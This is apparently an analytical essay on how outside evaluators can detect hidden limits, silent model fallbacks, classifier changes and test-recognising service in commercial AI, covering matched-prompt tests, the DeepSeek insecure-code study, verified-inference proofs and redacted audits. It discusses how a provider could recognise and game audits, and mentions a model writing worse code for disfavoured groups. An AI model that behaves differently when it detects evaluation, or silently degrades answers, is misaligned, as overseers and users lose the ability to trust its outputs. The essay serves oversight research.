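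An evaluator without access to Mythos could vary the stated purpose of a request instead. The model would write the same routine for combining results from thousands of machines, once for a climate model and once for pretraining a language model. The required code is identical, so a consistent difference in quality would be suspicious. This test is easier to run but weaker, because a good programmer might reasonably make different choices for the two purposes. Rewording each request several times would show how much the results change with wording alone.

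Either test would send the tasks to the company being examined. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that Anthropic required all Fable users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on those terms.

A positive result would show that Fable does worse when the task is frontier AI development and that the shared weights are not the reason. It could not show which of the three methods Anthropic used, or whether the cause was an intended limit or a faulty classifier or instruction.

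### The same code for different customers

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike had already run a large test with matched wording on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks, each combined with 121 versions of the model's instructions. A neutral version said only that the model generates code. Others added a customer or a place, such as a financial institution or Taiwan. The researchers sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

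None of the added details changed what the code had to do, so the restricted and unrestricted tasks were the same. This makes the results easier to interpret than a test of Fable would be. With the neutral instructions, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the model was told it was writing for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, though CrowdStrike calls it "almost 50%".

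The evidence for that one comparison is modest. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, and a simple test of 19% against 27.2% gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. Even if none of the details had any effect, several of the 120 versions would differ from the neutral one with a p-value that low by chance, and the worst would probably reach about 25%. CrowdStrike reports that several versions differed significantly from the neutral one but does not say which test it used or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

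The wider pattern is more persuasive. DeepSeek-R1 wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China). All three are politically sensitive in China, and random variation would not be concentrated on such subjects. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost never refused.

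An AI model judged the security of the code, and it agreed with a human on whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled answers. Errors at the same rate for every customer would mostly make a real difference harder to detect. But if the model was stricter when an answer mentioned a sensitive group, it could create a difference where none existed. CrowdStrike does not report hiding the customer's identity from the model. Removing names of customers and groups before judging would be a simple precaution in any such test.

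CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, without DeepSeek's app or API, so the cause must lie in the model and not in a classifier or hidden instruction on DeepSeek's servers. For some requests, the model wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning and then declined to help. Nobody outside Anthropic can examine Fable in this way.

The researchers had the model's weights but still could not establish intent, and they considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. They thought it more plausible that training to follow Chinese political rules had led the model to associate certain groups with negative traits, which then affected the code it wrote. A matched test can give good evidence that a model treats one kind of request worse without establishing the cause. Anthropic's limit is unusual because Anthropic stated its intent and outsiders never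 measured the effect.

### What the visible fallback made measurable

When a fallback leaves a record, evaluators can separate the two models' answers. Sometimes the record is stored outside the answer. Claude Code logs the switch as a separate event, so evaluators had to search the logs. Artificial Analysis, an evaluation company, found that Opus 4.8 had taken over on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly in science. It kept those answers in the score, so the score reflects what a user would get rather than what Fable can do.

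The results of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, show the benefit of having such records. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports these pass rates:

| | Tasks Fable completed without fallback | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, with fallback where triggered | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 24.0% |

The pass rate was 17.6% on the flagged tasks, which Opus 4.8 took over. The fallback is a more likely explanation for this than the difficulty of the tasks. GPT-5.5, which had no such fallback, did about as well on the full set as on the unflagged tasks, so the flagged ones were no harder for it. Under the silent limit, there would have been no log to divide the tasks by, and only the 22.0% would have been available.

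The article reports that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks, but a combined score of 22.0% implies that Opus 4.8 took over only about 15%. Evaluators may have counted refusals and switches differently, and this discrepancy is a reason to publish the result of each task.

Fable's return on 1 July allowed a comparison over time. The export controls had come after Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

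Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, found a drop of about 10 points on its software benchmark, and the drop was concentrated in that area. The benchmark has two categories. Integration covers building and connecting systems, and Observability covers diagnosing faults from the records that running systems produce. The June scores come from Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) and the July scores from Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

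| Test | June | July | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 |
| Observability | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 |
| Software score overall | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 |
| Professional-services tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

The overall software score is the simple average of the two categories, so Observability accounts for about nine-tenths of its fall. The overall drop of 10.7 points is too large to dismiss as noise. Mercor gives a margin of error of 6.2 points for the June score, and if the July score has the same margin, the margin for the difference is about 8.8 points.

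Anthropic had predicted more false positives in debugging, so the new classifier is the most likely cause. It may not be the only cause, because Mercor ran its June tests before the public launch, and the safeguards may already have been stricter on launch day than in the version Mercor tested.

The size of the loss also depends on how the benchmark treats a flagged task. Opus 4.8 had scored about 26 points below Fable on Observability. If the flagged tasks were typical and Opus 4.8 performed at its usual level on them, it would have had to answer about 74% of all tasks to cause a 19-point drop. If each flagged task simply counted as a failure, 28% would be enough. Mercor says that blocked prompts go to Opus 4.8 but does not report how many did. That count would show whether the classifier was interrupting most debugging tasks or a smaller share with a larger average loss on each.

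## What outside monitors need from providers

Monitors need providers to label every answer that came from a fallback model. Without those labels, evaluators cannot count the tasks that were rerouted from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8.

### Scoring a model that hands over to another

Anthropic promised this notice after the dispute over Fable's hidden limit. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that a spokesperson said, "You will see this every time it happens." When the API refuses a flagged request, the evaluator can retry it on Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure.

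Evaluators reported Fable's results differently. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable before its launch, reported a single blended score that included Opus 4.8's answers. Vals AI published both a blended score and one that counted refusals as failures. Agents' Last Exam gave a separate result for the tasks that Fable completed alone.

These choices can greatly change a model's ranking. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI's stricter score put Fable in 94th place on GPQA instead of second. Neither score is Fable's accuracy on the questions it answered itself. If Fable and Opus 4.8 were each right about 93% of the time, the stricter score of about 56% would mean that the classifier flagged about 40% of the questions. A reader who saw only the blended score would not know that Opus 4.8 had answered those questions.

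A blended score also changes little when a classifier becomes stricter. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable scored 53% with 9% of the questions flagged and sent to Opus 4.8, which scores more than 7 points lower. If the flagged questions were typical, sending them to Opus 4.8 lowered Fable's score by less than a point. Flagging 30% of the questions would lower it by only about another 1.6 points.

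The blended score is right for customers who leave the fallback on, and the stricter score for those whose software can't use it. To detect a targeted regression, an evaluator should track the share of flagged requests in each slice. If that share rises from 5% to 15%, and each newly flagged request is 20 points less likely to succeed, accuracy falls by 2 points, which takes about 2,500 questions to detect at a 16% flip rate. The evaluator could detect the rise in flags with about 110 questions before the change and 110 after it, without marking any answers.

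Published flag rates are hard to compare because they have different denominators. Anthropic said Fable fell back to another model in fewer than 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis found fallbacks in about 8% of tasks. For the later Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. The rate also varies by benchmark. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) separately recorded a rate of 9% on Humanity's Last Exam and 2% on a test of office work. Counts of flagged requests by subject would be more useful to outside monitors than any of these averages.

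Adding a notice costs a provider very little to build. The real cost is that attackers can read it too.

### Old versions and results by question

An evaluator can run a new version beside the old one only while the provider still serves the old one. Providers usually keep old snapshots available for some time after a new release, but eventually retire them because even a little-used model occupies expensive hardware. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, but evaluators can't use those weights unless the company also serves them. As a compromise, providers could bring retired snapshots back for a few announced days each quarter, which would cost less than serving them continuously.

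Changing the classifier changes the service, even if the model's weights stay the same. After Fable's return in July 2026, nobody outside Anthropic could rerun the June version with its original safeguards. Anthropic had a good reason to withdraw those safeguards, since researchers had found a way around them. In such cases, a provider could run an agreed set of questions through both configurations before the switch and publish the results.

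Those results should list every question separately. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June, but its September comparison lists the same model at 62. The evaluator may have changed the tests in its index, or Anthropic's stricter classifier may have lowered the score, and the two totals alone don't show which. With results by question, a reader could limit the comparison to questions that appear in both runs and check which of them the classifier had flagged.

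Publishing the questions would spoil a private test, but a provider or evaluator can publish an ID number, the subject, the score and the model that answered for each question. This takes almost no extra work. The drawback for the provider is that readers will find losses that its summary left out.

### A change log for the whole serving system

Each existing record covers part of the serving system. OpenAI's changelog shows when a model name moves to a new snapshot, and Anthropic's status page records faults. A complete log would also list changes to classifiers, hidden instructions, routing, default settings and compression, and give each change's date, the products affected and the approximate share of requests affected. With such a log, users in April 2026 would not have blamed the new Opus 4.7 for an instruction that Anthropic had added to Claude Code on the same day.

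Providers have reasons to resist disclosure. Competitors could learn how a company cuts its costs, and attackers would know when to retry old attacks against a new classifier.

A version code in each response would reveal less, because it changes whenever any part of the system changes but doesn't show which part. OpenAI introduced such a code, the system fingerprint, in November 2023. If the code also differs between groups of servers, evaluators can compare those groups. If a fault like Anthropic's 2025 misrouting sent 16% of requests to the wrong servers and lowered the success rate on those requests from 80% to 60%, an evaluator who could sort answers by server would need about 260 requests to detect the difference. Without that information, the evaluator would need about 970 questions and a baseline from before the fault.

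### Why a recognised test proves little

This assumes that the provider treats a test like any other request. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. In that test, the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while the steering wheel barely moves. When the software detected this pattern, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

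An AI provider could recognise a test from the account name, the text of a public benchmark or 50 identical requests in a row. Suppose it recognises a share q of the test requests and gives them normal service:

measured loss = true loss × (1 − q)

If q is 90%, a 20-point loss looks like a 2-point loss, and the evaluator needs about 100 times as many questions to detect it.

Auditors can't solve this problem by choosing their questions cleverly. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues considered a company that can change its model after an audit, as long as the model still gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions estimates a property such as fairness between groups better than random sampling. Large language models are close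 to this extreme, where a model can give the right answers to the auditor and arbitrary answers to everyone else.

Evaluators need accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts, with the usual payment methods, varied timing and test questions mixed into normal work. They can also send the same questions from a known evaluator's account and an unlinked one, then compare the answers with a paired test. A consistent gap would suggest that the provider treats the known account differently.

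Outside monitors need accounts that the provider cannot identify as theirs, so the provider cannot supply them itself. It can easily promise in its terms of service not to close accounts for testing, although it may still have to check the identity of customers who want access to cybersecurity tools. In tests before a launch, the provider knows that every request is a test. There is no evidence that Anthropic gave Artificial Analysis better service than it gave customers, but some of those tests would be worth repeating later from ordinary accounts.

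### Private questions and a private model

The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private puzzles on Fable 5 under the 30-day retention rule, but offered to publish results if it could run the test without handing over the questions. In July 2026 it tested another Anthropic model on questions it calls semi-private, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 90.4% on one set. This suggests that the foundation objected to Fable's terms rather than to testing Anthropic's models in general.

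Exempting evaluators from data retention would be the simplest answer, but they need ordinary accounts, and an exemption only they receive would identify them. A provider could avoid this by offering the same terms to many business customers, but it would then have fewer records for investigating misuse.

Other methods depend less on the provider's promise. Secure hardware can keep a prompt encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the chip. Some cryptographic methods let a computer process data without decrypting it, but they are far too slow for large models. An evaluator can also use each batch of questions once and then write a new one, which is expensive when experts write the questions.

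Outsiders could test for a restriction on Fable most clearly by comparing it with Mythos 5, but wider access to Mythos would increase the risk of leaks and misuse. Evaluators can reduce that risk with strict confidentiality rules. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

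A provider that still refuses access to the reference model could run the evaluator's tasks on it and return the answers. This protects the model but exposes the tasks to the provider, and the evaluator has to trust that the answers came from the right model.

### Paying for enough answers

Testing many slices of a modern reasoning model is expensive. Artificial Analysis paid about $2,200 for one run of Humanity's Last Exam with Fable 5, including the fallbacks. The Decoder notes that rerouted requests are still billed. With about 2,500 questions in the test, each answer cost nearly 90 cents. The 10,600-question set for monitoring 20 slices costs about $35 per run at GPT-4.1 prices, but would cost about $9,000 at that rate. Easier questions and lower reasoning effort would reduce the bill, but would also change the conditions being tested.

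Providers sometimes support evaluators by giving them free use of their models. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have provided access and tokens. This costs a provider little, but it makes the evaluator's requests easy to recognise, and the provider can withdraw the support. Evaluators would avoid both problems if they bought access through ordinary accounts, using money from several customers or a public fund.

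### Proving which model answered

Users who receive no notice of a fallback have to trust that none occurred. Verified inference replaces some of that trust with evidence that a particular model produced a particular answer. It has three main approaches.

In recomputation, a checker with the same weights reruns some requests and compares the answers. If a provider secretly diverts 5% of requests at random, rerunning 59 randomly chosen ones gives a 95% chance of including at least one diverted request. Rounding differences between servers can change an answer even when the request wasn't diverted, so the checker needs software that gives identical results or a rule for how much variation to accept. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this for open models, but the provider of a closed model would have to give an auditor the weights.

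With secure hardware, the chip signs a statement identifying the software and weights it has loaded, and the user checks the signature. This slows the service much less than cryptographic proof does. But the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers with physical access to the machine, which a provider or its data centre also has, have broken such protections.

In a cryptographic proof scheme, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short file that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then attaches to each answer a proof that anyone can check against the commitment. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that works this way.

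FlashProve's developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one GPU |
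| Sending the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Computation compared with ordinary service | About 72 times as much per GPU, or 94 times under the heaviest load |

No provider could practically generate proofs for all its traffic, but an audit needs far fewer. One GPU would take about 2.6 hours to generate proofs for 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens, and checking them would take nearly five hours. This would take longer for the largest commercial models.

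Work on zero-knowledge proofs of inference is moving quickly. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* mentions an earlier preprint that reported 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core. It also covers the start-up Attestable, which announced a system in August 2026. Attestable's early version handles at most 16,000 tokens and requires rounding some of the model's arithmetic to whole numbers.

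Asking for a proof could reveal that a request is a test, so the user should ask only after receiving the answer, choosing past requests at random or from the slices that matter. The provider would have to sign every answer when sending it and be able to reproduce it exactly later.

A proof that covers the weights and the calculation would expose a substituted model. It would also expose steering vectors and added fine-tuned weights, two of the methods Anthropic listed for Fable's hidden limit, because both change the calculation. It would not detect the third method, a modified prompt, unless it also showed the full input the model received. For a visible fallback, the provider could prove that Opus 4.8 produced the response, so the user would not have to rely on the notice alone. If Anthropic used the same commitment for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, outsiders could confirm that the two share weights.

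A commitment can also show that customers get the model that was evaluated. Pogorelec points out that evaluators cannot currently confirm this. If the proofs for the evaluation answers and the answers customers receive match the same commitment, both sets came from the same weights.

A valid proof does not show that a model's answers are good. A provider can commit to a model that has lost its knowledge of drug interactions and prove that each wrong answer came from that model. The proofs also depend on correct software. FlashProve's developers verified the protocol in the proof assistant Lean, but they do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

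### What METR learned inside Anthropic

Outside monitors can answer some questions only with the provider's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what inside access can add, although it concerns progress rather than regressions. To find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees.

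METR saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and the dates on which most employees could start using them. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. From public models alone, outsiders could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The internal scores and dates made that explanation much less plausible.

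METR could also compare a public report with the private version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report also put the central estimate just below two, but added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both versions could be literally true, but readers of the public one would have been less worried.

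For a suspected regression, the equivalent records would be internal scores by slice, classifier flag rates and routing logs. Without any testing, Anthropic's logs could have shown how often the cybersecurity classifier interrupted debugging after Fable's return.

The arrangement also had serious limits. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The remaining public evidence was mainly an aggregate score across many benchmarks, with an estimated speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant, but readers cannot examine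 much of the evidence that persuaded METR.

METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing in general terms what it could not discuss. This safeguard is valuable because it at least shows readers where evidence is missing. Redaction can be lighter than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which involved four companies, states that apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

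Providers can also reduce access during an audit. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped a planned check before METR reached a conclusion. The check concerned how Anthropic divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. An agreement for investigating a regression should therefore set the questions and the list of records in advance, and require the provider to announce anything it later withdraws.

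### Pledges, system specs and the law

*Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, proposes that AI companies pledge not to use undisclosed conditional interventions that degrade or alter answers. It also proposes that companies disclose other conditional interventions prominently, not in an obscure part of a long document. Employees who discovered a hidden intervention could then reasonably report it as a broken promise.

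Its other proposal is a "system spec". Companies already publish documents that guide training by describing how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is not doing so. A classifier that silently weakened Claude's answers would defeat that rule even if training had followed it perfectly. A system spec would apply the same standard to the whole serving system, including classifiers, routing and hidden instructions, and give outsiders a published standard to test against.

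The main objection is Anthropic's original defence of its hidden limit, that attackers can learn from a visible safeguard how to get past it. Delaying the notice would weaken this feedback, because an attacker who tries 1,000 wordings in a day would receive one daily total instead of 1,000 separate signals. But a delayed notice would not help someone who has already relied on a weakened answer. The provider would do better to notify every affected user immediately, naming only the broad category and keeping the classifier's score and the reason for the decision private. Attackers would still learn something, as they already do from Anthropic's visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

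A pledge is also hard to enforce. Only a handful of employees might know about an intervention aimed at a few customers, and they could be reluctant to risk their jobs by reporting it. Forethought itself calls the protection "rather weak" and says third-party verification should eventually follow.

The law covers only part of what outside monitors need. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers to publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, including any general restrictions on its use. A company would probably have to mention a restricted category in that report, but it need not notify users whose requests trigger the restriction. Large developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, but the act gives evaluators no right of access. Its whistleblower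 protections cover reports of catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act itself, so an employee who reported that a model had secretly become worse at tax law might not qualify.

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document their models and tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limits. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand API or source code access. Independent researchers and customers have no such right, so they still depend on what the provider agrees to show them.

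Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could read METR's unredacted assessment.
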